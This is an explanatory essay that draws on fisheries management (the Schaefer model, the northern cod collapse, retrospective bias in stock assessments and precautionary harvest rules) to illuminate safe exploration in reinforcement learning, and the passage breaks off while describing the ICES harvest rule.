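# Learning safety limits while acting: what fisheries management suggests for AI systems

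## What does it mean to learn a limit while acting under it?

The problem of learning a limit while acting under it arises when an actor gains by increasing some quantity, serious harm begins past a level the actor does not know, and most of the evidence about that level comes from the actor's own conduct. The evidence is usually noisy and often late, and the level may move. A fishing fleet, for example, earns more by catching more, up to the point where the catch depletes the population. A robot faces the same problem if it can find out how fast it may safely move only by moving. Fisheries science and machine learning have worked on the problem mostly separately. Fisheries science has been setting catches under unknown limits for the better part of a century. Machine learning has a newer literature on safe exploration, which means learning by trial while keeping every trial, not only the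 final result, within the constraints.

The limit here is the true level of a state or an action beyond which serious harm follows. Nobody observes it directly, so a fishery manager or a learning program uses a limit estimate, a best guess that changes as the data and models change.

People took some time to accept that fisheries had any limit to estimate. Tsikliras and Froese (2019), in *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, recall that Thomas Huxley, advising the British government in the nineteenth century, declared that people could not overexploit marine fish. Steam trawlers and the collapse of the North Sea herring proved him wrong. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea obliged its signatories to manage the fish in their own waters by reference to a maximum catch.

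### The simplest stock model

A stock is a group of fish of one species that managers treat as a unit. Its biomass is the total weight of its fish, and its spawning biomass is the weight of the mature fish alone. Recruitment is the number of young fish that enter the stock each year. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Introduction to stock assessment* defines entry as the point when fish are large or old enough for a fishery or survey to catch. Fishing mortality is the rate at which fishing removes fish. In Tsikliras and Froese's example, a value of 0.6 means that fishing kills about 60% of the average number of fish present during the year. Maximum sustainable yield is the largest average catch that a stock can support indefinitely under existing conditions.

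As Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence*, point out, nobody can observe spawning biomass or fishing mortality directly, so scientists infer them through models. The most common of the simple ones dates from 1954 and bears the name of Milner Schaefer, who worked on tuna and could not tell how old a tuna was. It therefore ignores age altogether. Bonfil, in *Fishery stock assessment models and their application to sharks*, sets it out as a piece of bookkeeping, in which next year's biomass is this year's biomass plus surplus production minus the catch:

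next biomass = B + rB(1 − B/K) − catch

Here B is the present biomass, K is the carrying capacity (the biomass the stock would reach without fishing) and r is the intrinsic rate of increase (the rate at which a very small stock would grow). The middle term is the surplus production. It is zero when there are no fish and also when the stock reaches K, where deaths cancel out births and growth. It peaks at B = K/2, and the peak value, r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4, is the maximum sustainable yield. The stock stays constant if the manager takes exactly the surplus each year and shrinks if the catch is larger.

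### Two stocks and one catch

Consider two stocks, each at its carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes. One has r = 0.4 and can sustain a catch of 100 tonnes a year. The other has r = 0.2 and can sustain 50. A manager who does not know which stock is in the water allows 75 tonnes a year, the midpoint. The model then gives these biomasses, in tonnes:

| After | r = 0.4 | r = 0.2 | Gap, as a share of the larger |
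|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 925 | 925 | none |
| 2 years | 878 | 864 | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 806 | 729 | 10% |
| 10 years | 767 | 575 | 25% |
| 20 years | 752 | 311 | 59% |

The productive stock settles at 750 tonnes, where its annual surplus is exactly 75 tonnes, and can stay there indefinitely. The other stock never produces more than 50 tonnes in a year, so it shrinks every year, and in the twenty-seventh year the permitted catch exceeds all the fish that remain. Its fishing mortality rises throughout, because the same 75 tonnes is 7.5% of the stock at the start, 13% after ten years and 24% after twenty.

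After two years, one of these fisheries is sound and the other is heading for ruin, but their biomasses differ by less than 2%, which is too little for an ordinary survey to detect. In *Quantifying the effects of sample size and species distribution*, von Szalay, Laman and colleagues (2024) simulated the trawl survey that United States government scientists run in the Gulf of Alaska, normally every second year. They measured error by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an estimate divided by its mean, and they class anything under 20% as desirable. For three of their four species, it was between about 3% and 21%, depending on the number of vessels and the estimation method. For sablefish, which live deep, it was 20% or higher.

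Those figures cover only sampling error. The share of the fish that a given net catches also varies from year to year, and Francis, Hurst and Renwick (2003), in *Quantifying annual variation in catchability for commercial and research fishing*, put that variation at about 20% for typical New Zealand stocks. The squares of the two errors add, so a survey with 15% sampling error has a total error of about 25%. With that much error, even the ten-year gap between the stocks is no wider than one standard deviation of a single survey.

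A series of surveys distinguishes the two histories better than any single survey. Ten yearly surveys, each with an error of 25%, would separate them by about two standard deviations if the manager already knew K and the average performance of the net. By then the poorer stock has lost more than 40% of its weight, and the catch must fall by more than a third just to stop the decline.

### Why the evidence comes late

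The productivity of the stock, r, is hard to learn partly because instruments are poor and partly because r affects the biomass only through the product r × B(1 − B/K), whose second factor is close to zero when the stock is nearly full. The difference between r = 0.4 and r = 0.2 changes annual growth by 14 tonnes when the stock is at 925 tonnes, and by 50 tonnes when it is at 500. The manager therefore learns fastest about productivity after fishing the stock down, but needs to know the productivity to judge whether fishing it down is safe.

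Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argued in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993) that managers have to find the best level of exploitation by trial and error, that natural variability hides the early effects of taking too much, and that overexploitation is severe and often irreversible by the time it becomes visible. Tsikliras and Froese report the related criticism that nobody can determine a stock's maximum sustainable yield without first going well past it. These claims seem right for a fishery with only its own catch records, but they are too strong where managers have outside knowledge. Bonfil notes that modern versions of the model can use independent estimates of r, and a manager who knew from the biology of the species that r could not be 0.4 would not choose 75 tonnes.

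The choice of catch also determines what the manager will know later. In *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, Walters and Hilborn (1975) objected to the usual practice of fitting a model, treating its estimates as correct and fishing accordingly. A fishery managed this way can settle at a level that is not the best and produce no data that would reveal this. They proposed counting information among the benefits of a harvest, so that a manager might deliberately vary the catch to learn about the stock. Control theorists call this probing, and it sacrifices some yield. In the example, either stock could support a catch of 50 tonnes, but on the productive one this gives up half the possible yield. Walters and Hilborn remarked that most fisheries had "luckily" already gone through uncontrolled overfishing, which left data on a wide range of stock sizes.

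Old data help only if the stock still behaves as it did when they were collected, and many stocks do not. In *Abrupt declines in fish productivity often precede stock collapses in marine fisheries*, Pélissié, Devictor and colleagues (2026) examined the productivity of 315 stocks around the world and found an abrupt shift in 25.7% of them. Productivity fell in 42 stocks, with the northern cod off Newfoundland among the clearest cases, and rose in 39. They counted a shift only when two detection methods agreed; without that requirement, the count would double. Eleven of the 42 stocks whose productivity fell later collapsed, most of them 4 to 12 years after the drop.

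In the model, such a shift is a change in r. Suppose the productive stock has settled at 750 tonnes under its safe catch of 75, and r then falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The limit on the yearly catch drops from 100 tonnes to 50, even though the fleet has changed nothing. The stock now grows by only 37.5 tonnes a year, and the catch that was safe for decades begins to destroy it. The first sign is a 5% loss of biomass in a year, which a survey could easily miss. Even when managers notice a decline, they may disagree about its cause. Klaer (2015) observes that accepting a shift in productivity moves the blame for a low stock from fishing to the environment, and so relieves management of responsibility for it.

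### The same problem for a learning machine

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical reward. Write x for the state of the world, u for the program's action and f for the rule by which the one follows from the other, so that the next state is f(x, u). Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, state the problem in roughly this form:

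maximise the expected sum of γᵗ × reward(xₜ, uₜ), subject to h(xₜ) ≤ 0 at every time t

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The function h measures how close the state is to violating the constraint. It is negative when the state is within the constraint, zero at the boundary and positive when the state violates it. For a fish stock, x is the biomass, u is the catch, the reward is the value of the catch, and h is the limit minus the biomass.

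This is safe exploration because the constraint applies while the program is still learning. Every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it tries must satisfy h(x) ≤ 0, not just the final one. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states that poor performance is tolerable during learning but unsafe behaviour is not. A developer with a faithful simulator can avoid the difficulty by letting the program make its mistakes there. Such simulators are rare in robotics and autonomous driving, as Yang and colleagues note, and none has ever existed for an ocean.

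Researchers treat different parts of the problem as unknown. Yang and colleagues treat f as unknown, so the program can detect a violation but cannot predict which actions lead to one. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the program is given f but has only noisy measurements of the constraint function, h. A fishery manager knows neither r, which is part of f, nor the limit, which is part of h.

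Either way, the program needs some prior information to certify even its first action as safe, so the usual methods give it a set of starting states known to be safe. They also assume that neighbouring states behave alike, since otherwise the program could not use data from inside the safe region to learn about states outside it. The Schaefer curve similarly lets the manager use observations near K as evidence about K/2. But the curve may have the wrong shape. In Fox's rival model, the peak is at 37% of carrying capacity instead of 50%.

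*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, considers tuning a robot's controller on the real machine. In each trial, the program picks values for the controller's adjustable parameters, runs the robot, and records how well it performed and how close it came to an obstacle. More aggressive settings may perform better, but at some unknown setting the robot hits something. The program has to choose each new trial from the noisy results of earlier ones, and the robot must keep adequate clearance every time. The constraint can also be less physical. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same requirement to systems that learn from people's judgments of their behaviour. It proves for one method that, under its assumptions, every policy executed in training satisfies the constraints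 with high probability.

### Recoverable and irreversible violations

The condition h(x) ≤ 0 treats all violations alike. If the robot must stay at least 10 centimetres from the obstacle, passing at 8 centimetres and crashing both violate the condition. A near miss gives the program a useful measurement and lets it try again, but a crash may destroy the robot and prevent further trials.

Fisheries show the same spread. Many managers now treat the fishing mortality that produces the maximum sustainable yield as a ceiling, yet Hilborn points out in *a quick explanation of overfished fully fished and overfishing* that people have fished some populations above that rate for centuries, and that a small excess may reduce yield very little. In the model, too, the loss is small. The ceiling for the stock with r = 0.2 is a rate of 0.1 a year, and a fleet that fishes at 0.11 ends up with a stock of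 450 tonnes and a yield of 49.5 tonnes a year, a loss of 1%. The stock survives because a constant rate takes fewer fish as the stock shrinks, whereas a constant catch of 75 tonnes takes the same amount however scarce the fish become.

The other end is what Fisheries and Oceans Canada calls serious harm, in which depletion has impaired a stock's capacity to reproduce and the damage may be irreversible or only slowly reversible. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* raises the possibility that a stock depleted enough will stay depleted even after fishing eases. The Schaefer model rules this out because any stock above zero in the model grows back once fishing stops. A manager who trusted it completely would therefore regard every mistake short of eliminating the stock as repairable. Tsikliras and Froese list these optimistic predictions for depleted stocks among the standard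 criticisms of the model.

A trap is a state from which the learner cannot recover, and the learner may enter one well before any visible violation. When a robot is moving too fast to stop but has not yet touched the obstacle, h is still negative, but no remaining action will prevent the collision. Yang and colleagues therefore confine the learner to a "feasible zone" of state-action pairs from which there is always some way to continue safely.

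### Errors in the state and errors in the limit

An actor that crosses a limit by mistake may have misjudged its own position or the limit. Suppose a manager estimates a stock at 400 tonnes and believes that serious harm begins if it falls to 200. If the stock is only 300 tonnes, the error is in the state estimate, and better surveys will reduce it. If the stock is 400 tonnes but harm begins at 300, the error is in the limit estimate, and even repeated perfect counts at 400 may not reduce it. The manager of the two stocks faced the second kind of error from the start, knowing the biomass exactly but the sustainable catch only to within a factor of two.

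Because managers usually judge a stock by the ratio of its estimated size to a reference level, its official status can change even when the stock itself has not. Silvar-Viladomiu, Minto and colleagues (2021), in *Moving reference point goalposts and implications for fisheries sustainability*, compiled the history of revisions to reference levels for data-rich stocks in the north-east Atlantic and devised methods to separate their effects from changes in the stock. This is difficult because the same model, fitted to the same data, often produces both numbers. Magnusson and Hilborn (2004), in *What is it in fisheries data that tells us about population abundance?*, add that the uncertainty in a stock estimate depends on the choice of model as well as on the information in the data. Switching models may therefore change both the estimated size of the stock and its limit.

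## Why did closely monitored fish stocks collapse?

Canada surveyed the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador every year from 1978, fitted models to the results and used the models to set quotas. In 1992 it closed the fishery because almost no spawning fish were left. For about a decade, the managers had believed that the sea held far more cod than it did, so their first mistake was about the state of the stock rather than its limit.

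### Northern cod from the 1968 peak to the moratorium

People had fished this stock since about 1481. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), a panel's report to the Canadian fisheries minister, puts the average catch in the century before 1950 at some 250,000 tonnes a year, with no obvious sign of decline. Large European trawlers then began to work the offshore banks where cod gather to spawn. The catch peaked in 1968 at about 810,000 tonnes, of which foreign fleets took about 690,000 and Canada 120,000. These figures come from *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1991), an account by three of the government scientists who assessed the stock. By 1978 the total catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

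The first quotas that looked effective, from 1973 to 1976, did not stop the decline because they were too high to restrain the fleets. The fleets caught far less than the quotas allowed, yet fishing mortality approached 1.0, a rate that removes about 63% of the available fish in a year.

In 1977 Canada extended its jurisdiction to 200 nautical miles and cut the foreign share of the catch. Its managers adopted a target called F0.1, the level of fishing at which a small increase adds only a tenth as much yield per young fish as it would in an unfished stock. For northern cod this meant a fishing mortality of 0.20, or about 18% of the harvestable fish each year (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*). Until 1983 the managers aimed for 0.16 to let the stock rebuild. From 1982 the annual catch was between 230,000 and 266,000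 tonnes, close to the old average, and the stock seemed to be growing.

The scientists measured abundance using the research survey and the commercial catch rate, the amount of cod that trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. The survey always gave the more pessimistic result. The scientists usually settled on a stock size midway between the two, and Baird and colleagues concede that they had no justification for this. When the 1984 and 1985 surveys came out low, the scientists noted that the water near the bottom was the coldest since the series began, and suspected that the cold had kept cod out of the survey's reach. The 1986 survey was much higher, and it strongly influenced the 1987 assessment, which put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later data showed that the 1986 survey was an overestimate. By 1990 the scientists had cut their figure for the 1986 biomass to about 60%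 of their 1987 estimate.

Fisheries scientists call this a retrospective revision, a change in the estimate for a past year once later data are added. It came after the fleet had already taken its catches. Harris concluded that fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977. The stock had still grown until 1984 because recruitment happened to be good, and this growth had seemed to confirm that the policy worked. Then the 1983 and 1984 year groups turned out to be among the weakest in a 28-year record.

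The quotas fell much more slowly than the estimates. Fishing at the target rate in 1989 would have yielded 125,000 tonnes. The quota was 235,000, which the scientists expected to keep the biomass stable, and the fleet took about 250,000. In February 1990 the Harris panel put fishing mortality at 0.45 or more, enough to remove at least 36% of the available fish in a year. It urged cutting it to 0.30 immediately and to 0.20 as soon as feasible, though it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

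For 1991, the target rate implied a catch of 100,000 tonnes. The government's scientific advisory committee calculated this figure but advised that the quota need not go that low that year, so the committee of officials and industry representatives that met next never considered it. They debated 150,000, 170,000 and 200,000. The lowest of these came from a rule that moved the quota only halfway to its target each year. If the target had stayed at 100,000, the quota would have fallen from 200,000 to 150,000, then 125,000, then 112,500, which was still too high after three years. The minister chose 190,000, although the scientists said that even 170,000 would mean fishing at double the target rate.

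The moratorium came the next year. By then, spawning biomass had fallen nearly a hundredfold, as Hutchings and colleagues report. Most of Newfoundland's coastal communities depended on cod, and the closure put tens of thousands of people out of work. The government at first expected the moratorium to last two years (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021, *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*). It lasted until 2024, and by then scientists had lowered their estimate of the stock's limit.

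### How catch rates can hide a decline

A fishery's own catch rate is a cheap and plentiful measure of abundance, but it need not fall in step with the stock. A common way to write the relationship is:

catch rate = q × Bᵇ

B is the biomass, q is the catchability (how effectively a unit of fishing catches fish) and b describes how the catch rate responds to the biomass. If b is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If b is below 1, the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. The table uses b = 0.5 and shows what happens when an analyst wrongly assumes b = 1.

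| Biomass left | Catch rate left | Analyst's overestimate of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 71% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 45% | 2.2 times |
| 10% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 1% | 10% | 10 times |

An 80% fall in biomass therefore cuts the catch rate by only 55%. The catch rate becomes a less accurate measure of biomass as the stock shrinks, which is when managers most need accuracy.

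Hyperstability, in which catch rates fall more slowly than the stock, usually occurs because fishing boats go where fish gather rather than sampling the sea at random. The offshore trawlers worked mainly in winter, on cod that had gathered to spawn. If a shrinking stock forms fewer gatherings of the same density, a trawl towed through one of them catches as much as before. Hyperstability also makes a decline harder to tell from chance variation. If the catch rate is proportional to the square root of biomass (b = 0.5), a 10% loss of biomass lowers the catch rate by only about 5%. Detecting a signal half as large against the same noise takes about four times as many observations.

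A rise in q has a similar effect. Better engines, nets and fish-finders raise q by letting a boat catch more from the same stock. The catch rate for northern cod more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, and Baird and colleagues later attributed part of the increase to changes in the fleet's efficiency. Collecting more catch records from the same boats corrects neither problem. With any positive b and a constant q, the catch rate must eventually fall if the stock does, but a rising q can push the catch rate up while the stock declines.

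### Competing explanations of the cod collapse

Wiedenmann and Jensen's *Uncertainty in stock assessment estimates for New England groundfish and its impact* repeats the best-known explanation, that catch rates rose as the cod declined, inflating the biomass estimates and leading to excessive quotas and a fleet too large for the stock. The government scientists' reconstruction only partly fits this explanation. It shows the biomass rising about two and a half times between the mid-1970s and 1984, and the catch rate beginning to fall in 1986. For most of the period, then, the catch rate exaggerated a real recovery.

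Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, tested the explanation by trying other formulas for the link between catch rate and stock size, and by re-estimating the past population from survey data alone. Using catch rates had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed formula was a significant factor in the collapse. Hyperstability is a real hazard, but northern cod may be a poor example of it.

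The 1986 survey was also in error, and the scientists may have made matters worse by how they treated the surveys. They looked for a reason to doubt the low results of 1984 and 1985, then relied on the high result of 1986. They were partly right, since later analysis confirmed that the two low results were too low. But checking bad news harder than good news biases an estimate even when every measurement is unbiased. Suppose that a stock is stable and a survey of it has a random error of 25%. If managers accept every result above the previous level but replace every result below it with a second survey, the figure they use will be about 10% too high on average.

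Hutchings and colleagues put more of the blame on how the government handled its science. In 1986 George Winters, a senior scientist in the fisheries department, wrote that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977 by relying too heavily on trawler catch rates. He also objected to settling on a value between the catch-rate and survey estimates. He argued that both could be wrong in the same direction, or that only one could be wrong, in which case scientists should correct or drop it. The advisory committee's revised figures implied that catches at the target rate should have been 30% to 70% lower than it had advised. The committee still called the uncertainty "not unusual" for a cod stock and restated its earlier estimates of growth. Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached much the same conclusion as Winters in a review for the inshore fishers' association,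 but the department dismissed the review as superficial.

Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, and the Harris panel put more weight on short and unreliable data series as an explanation. But it also thought that scientists' strong belief that the policy was working had kept them from heeding the increasingly sceptical inshore fishers. Mistaken estimates cannot explain the last quotas, because the scientists had revised their estimate of the stock downward by 1989, and the quotas for 1989 and 1991 were still almost twice the catch they had calculated for the target rate.

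A third explanation is that the environment changed. The water was unusually cold in the mid-1980s, and the year groups born in 1983 and 1984 were weak. Some flatfish that boats hardly fished also became scarcer in the 1984 and 1985 surveys. The scientists took this as a sign that the surveys were missing fish, but conditions could equally have worsened for several species at once. Pélissié and colleagues found an abrupt drop in the productivity of northern cod, which supports the environmental explanation. Winters's analysis counts against part of it. Other scientists had blamed cold water for the decline in inshore catches, but Winters found that these catches fell as the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock.

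Cold or hunger might also have raised natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing. Assessors often assume this rate is constant. For the Gulf of Maine cod further south, Wiedenmann and Jensen describe one model with natural mortality fixed at 0.2 and another in which it rises to 0.4. With natural mortality at 0.2 and fishing at the northern cod target of 0.2, about 14% of an age group survives five years. Raising fishing to 0.45 reduces survival to 4%, while keeping fishing on target and doubling natural mortality reduces it to 5%. A manager who saw only the number of survivors could not easily tell these causes apart, though they require different remedies. Both may have affected the northern cod. In that case the excess fishing mattered even more, because it left fewer old fish to carry the stock through years of poor recruitment.

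Schijns and colleagues estimated what the stock could have yielded under firmer control. They fitted a modified Schaefer model to catches going back to 1508 and to survey data for the last few decades. When the stock is below a quarter of carrying capacity, their version multiplies the growth term by 4B/K, so a stock at 10% of capacity grows at only 40% of the usual rate. Their results suggest that if Canada had stabilised fishing effort and mortality after it took control, the fishery could have sustained a precautionary catch indefinitely. This makes it less likely that the collapse was unavoidable, but it does not settle the argument over the environment. The model includes random variation in growth but no lasting change in productivity. If the stock became less productive in the 1980s, the sustainable catch would have been smaller than the model's estimate. The result also rests partly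 on expert judgment, because the team set ranges in advance for how depleted the stock was at several dates. Turning off the later ranges and using the program's defaults made little difference.

### Whether other stocks show the same errors

Wiedenmann and Jensen found a similar failure in New England, where managers had been trying since 2004 to rebuild cod, flounder and other bottom-dwelling fish. Between 2004 and 2014, catches were on average 29% below target, but the fraction of the fish that the fleets removed was 151% above target. A stock with those averages would have held less than a third of the biomass that its managers assumed. As with the first northern cod quotas, the fleets stayed within a permitted catch that was far too large. Overestimated abundance was the biggest contributor, and recruitment had also often been below historical levels. Nine of the 14 stocks under rebuilding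 plans had still not recovered. Wiedenmann and Jensen could not say why the assessments overestimated abundance so much.

The broadest evidence comes from *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (2024), in which Edgar, Bates and colleagues compared old and new assessments of 230 stocks. Of the 986 assessments, they used the most recent for each stock as the benchmark for the other 756. They compared each older assessment's estimate of spawning biomass in its final year, as a share of the stock's historical maximum, with the latest assessment's estimate for that same year.

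The older assessments were only 11.5% too high on average, but the error varied widely. The older figure was more than 1.5 times the latest one in 17% of the assessments, and more than double in 8.5%. On average, the older assessments were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. Overestimates tended to be smaller for stocks with long data series and larger for stocks in fast-warming waters.

For depleted stocks, the overestimate was concentrated in the final year of each assessment, the year managers use to set the next quota. This can make a flat stock appear to be recovering. If a stock stays at 100 tonnes and each assessment is right about the past but 20% too high for the current year, every assessment shows a rise from 100 to 120 tonnes in its final year. The next assessment corrects that year to 100 and shows a new rise a year later. Edgar and colleagues call these "phantom recoveries".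 GEOMAR's *Fisheries Research Overestimates Fish Stocks* (2024) identifies two in North Sea sole, in 2018 and 2021, and reports that the mistaken advice led to continued high catches, which prevented a real recovery.

The size of a fish stock is hardest to estimate for the final year of an assessment. Many assessments work backwards from catches. Once fishers have caught most of the fish born in a given year, scientists can add up those catches, allow for natural deaths, and calculate how many there must have been. For fish born recently, most of the catches are still to come, so the estimate depends on surveys, catch rates and assumptions.

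Assessors have a standard check for this. They remove the last year of data, fit the model again, and compare the estimate for the new final year with the full-data estimate for that same year. They repeat this five to seven times, removing one more year each time, and average the proportional differences into a number called Mohn's rho. If rho is 0.5, final-year estimates have averaged 50% too high, and the assessor can divide the current estimate by 1.5. In West Hawaii Today's *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier than scientists thought* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, Ray Hilborn responded to Edgar and colleagues by saying that many managers already look back in this way for a tendency to over- or undercount. The correction helps only if the error stays about the same size, and the check cannot detect an error present in both the shortened and full runs.

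### How reliable is the comparison of old and new assessments?

The study by Edgar and colleagues has the same problem. Steven Cadrin, an assessment scientist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, told the New York Times that its findings were "invalid", partly because the latest assessments may be just as wrong as the earlier ones. Dividing an old estimate by a new one shows only how much they differ. If a stock is really 100 tonnes, an old estimate of 150 and a new one of 130 give a ratio of 1.15, but the old estimate was 50% too high. An old estimate of 100 and a new one of 87 give the same ratio, even though the old one was correct.

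Edgar and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the latest assessment should be the most accurate on average because it uses the longest series of data and the most knowledge about how to build the model. This is reasonable for years well in the past, but it can fail if natural mortality has risen and the assessors have not noticed. Estimating the earlier stock by adding up later catches then leaves out the extra fish that died naturally. The new estimate of the past is too low, and an accurate old assessment looks too optimistic. The comparison therefore shows that the two sets of estimates disagree, but it is weaker evidence of which set is wrong.

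Random error in the assessments could produce some of the more striking contrast between overfished and healthy stocks. Edgar and colleagues called a stock overfished if its latest assessment put it below 40% of its maximum, and then compared older estimates with that same assessment. Suppose that every stock is truly at 40%, and that every assessment has an independent random error of about 30% and no bias. About half the stocks will fall below the line only because their latest estimates happen to be low, so their older estimates will look about 27% too high. In the other half, the older estimates will look about 21% too low.

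Edgar and colleagues found a pattern like this. Estimates made 14 years earlier were twice the later ones for collapsed stocks and about 19% too low for the least depleted stocks. Chance errors could also explain why the gap widened with time, because assessments a year or two apart share most of their data, and so most of their errors, while assessments far apart share fewer.

The authors tested for something like this by classing stocks by their status five years before the final assessment year, and the results changed little. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the earlier status also came from the latest assessment, it would carry much of the same error, since a model that underestimates a stock in one year usually does so in neighbouring years. A stronger test would sort the stocks by a third assessment, or by a survey that neither of the compared assessments used. In real data, some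 stocks are so depleted that no plausible error could put them in the wrong group, so the artificial effect is smaller than in the example. It probably explains part of the contrast but not all of it, and it cannot explain the 11.5% average, which covers all the stocks without sorting them.

The estimate of hidden collapses is weaker than the average. Edgar and colleagues define collapse as a biomass below 10% of the historical maximum. The latest assessments put 13 stocks below that level, but Edgar and colleagues argue that the true number is probably 24. They adjusted each stock for its own past bias, assuming that its current assessment will prove as wrong after ten years as its old ones did. The additional 11 collapses are projections that nobody has observed. The estimate also appears sensitive to the analysis. *Overfished fisheries are generally much more depleted than indicated by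 stock assessment models*, a 2024 conference abstract by the same group (Edgar, Bates and colleagues), gives more than three times the recognised number, while the published paper gives 1.85 times.

The sample leans towards well-studied stocks in rich countries, and Hilborn told the New York Times that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment. Scientists do not agree on how common the bias is even among assessed stocks, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025), which is sympathetic to the study.

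Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published alongside the study, accept its findings and attribute them to standard models overestimating how fast depleted stocks grow. A model with that fault will forecast a recovery, later data will fail to show one, and the assessors will revise their past estimates downward and forecast a recovery again. Froese and Pauly cite a comparison in which a two-parameter model fitted catch and biomass records for nearly 100 stocks better than a widely used complex model did, especially at low stock sizes. They therefore recommend simpler models. The mechanism is plausible and would produce phantom recoveries, but using a simpler model is not enough to prevent them. The two-parameter model, Schaefer's, is also too optimistic about very depleted stocks, and Schijns and colleagues, including Froese and Pauly, had to alter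 it for that reason.

They also recommend that managers who seriously doubt an estimate use the lower end of its confidence interval instead of the middle. This may not give enough protection if the interval understates the real uncertainty. Edgar and colleagues found that estimates for the same stock and year changed by a factor of 1.4 on average between assessments, and that such changes can far exceed the models' reported uncertainty. If a model's reported error is 15%, for example, the lower end of its 95% interval is roughly 70% to 75% of the estimate. In the 17% of cases where the old estimate was more than 1.5 times the later one, the later estimate was below 67% of the old one, so a manager who had used the lower end would still have assumed too many fish.

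## How do precautionary harvest rules work, and have they worked?

A harvest rule is a formula that turns an estimate of the fish stock into an allowed catch or fishing rate. The formula is fixed in advance, so the parties agree on how to respond to a lower estimate before they get one. Managers adopt such rules to avoid the kind of bargaining that happened over northern cod, where Canadian officials renegotiated the quota every year and, when the scientists' estimates fell, the quota fell by less.

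### The 1995 agreements

The idea entered international law three years after the cod moratorium, in the United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers stocks that straddle national waters or migrate across the high seas. The agreement, as published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), requires states to use the best scientific evidence available, keep stocks able to produce the maximum sustainable yield, and apply a precautionary approach. Under Article 6, this approach means being more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate. States may not cite a lack of good science as a reason to delay action. They must also choose reference points for each stock and decide beforehand what they will do if the stock passes them.

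The *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (Centre for International Law, 1995) prints the treaty with an annex that distinguishes limits from targets. States must keep the risk of crossing a limit very low, while a fishery should meet its targets on average. IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, singles out one provision in its summary as a significant step. That provision makes the fishing mortality that gives the maximum sustainable yield a minimum standard for limits, whereas many managers had been using it as a target.

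In the same year, FAO's member states adopted a voluntary Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries, which extends the precautionary approach to fisheries within a single country's waters. FAO's *The precautionary approach to fisheries and its implications for fishery research, technology* explains that these measures were taken because the condition of many stocks showed that existing management was inadequate.

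Neither document gives a number for "very low", so each jurisdiction had to decide how cautious to be at a given level of uncertainty.

### Building a rule step by step

The productive stock in the two-stock example has r = 0.4 and a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes. Its maximum sustainable yield is 100 tonnes, reached at a biomass of 500 tonnes and a fishing rate of 0.2. The simplest harvest rule is to fish at 0.2 every year, which is safer than a constant catch. But if the manager is wrong and r is really 0.2, the fleet removes fish as fast as the stock can grow even when it is very small, and the stock dwindles towards zero.

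The manager could add an estimated limit of, say, 200 tonnes and close the fishery when the stock is below it. The fleet would then fish at the full rate until the stock fell to the limit, and stop. With an ordinary survey error of 25%, the fishery would open and close almost at random when the stock was near the limit.

So the manager also sets a trigger point, here 400 tonnes, and reduces the fishing rate in a straight line between the two:

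rate = 0.2 × (B − 200) / (400 − 200), for B between 200 and 400

When the stock is 400 tonnes, the fleet may catch 80 tonnes, a rate of 0.2. At 300 tonnes the rate is 0.1 and the catch is 30 tonnes, so a 25% drop in the stock cuts the catch by more than 60%. The target of 500 tonnes is above the trigger point, and fishing at a rate of 0.2 should keep the stock near that target.

If r is really 0.2, the stock settles at 333 tonnes under this rule, with a yearly catch of 44 tonnes, or 89% of the maximum it could sustain. The manager still believes that r is 0.4, but the rule reduces the catch as biomass falls, whatever the cause.

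This all depends on measuring biomass accurately. If each assessment is also 50% too high, the manager sets catches for 306 tonnes of fish when the sea holds 204. The stock then settles just above the estimated limit, with almost no margin for a bad year.

### The Canadian, American and ICES versions

The figures in that example follow the provisional rule in Fisheries and Oceans Canada's 2009 policy framework. That rule sets the limit estimate at 40% of the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and the trigger point at 80%. Canadian managers call the range between these two points the cautious zone. The critical zone is below the cautious zone, and there managers must keep catches as low as possible.

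In the north-east Atlantic, governments take their advice from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body. The ICES limit estimate, called Blim, usually comes from the history of recruitment. For mackerel, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), it is the lowest spawning biomass that has produced good recruitment, which happened in 2002, 2004 and 2005. Below the trigger point, the advised fishing rate falls in proportion to biomass:

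rate = full rate × B / trigger point

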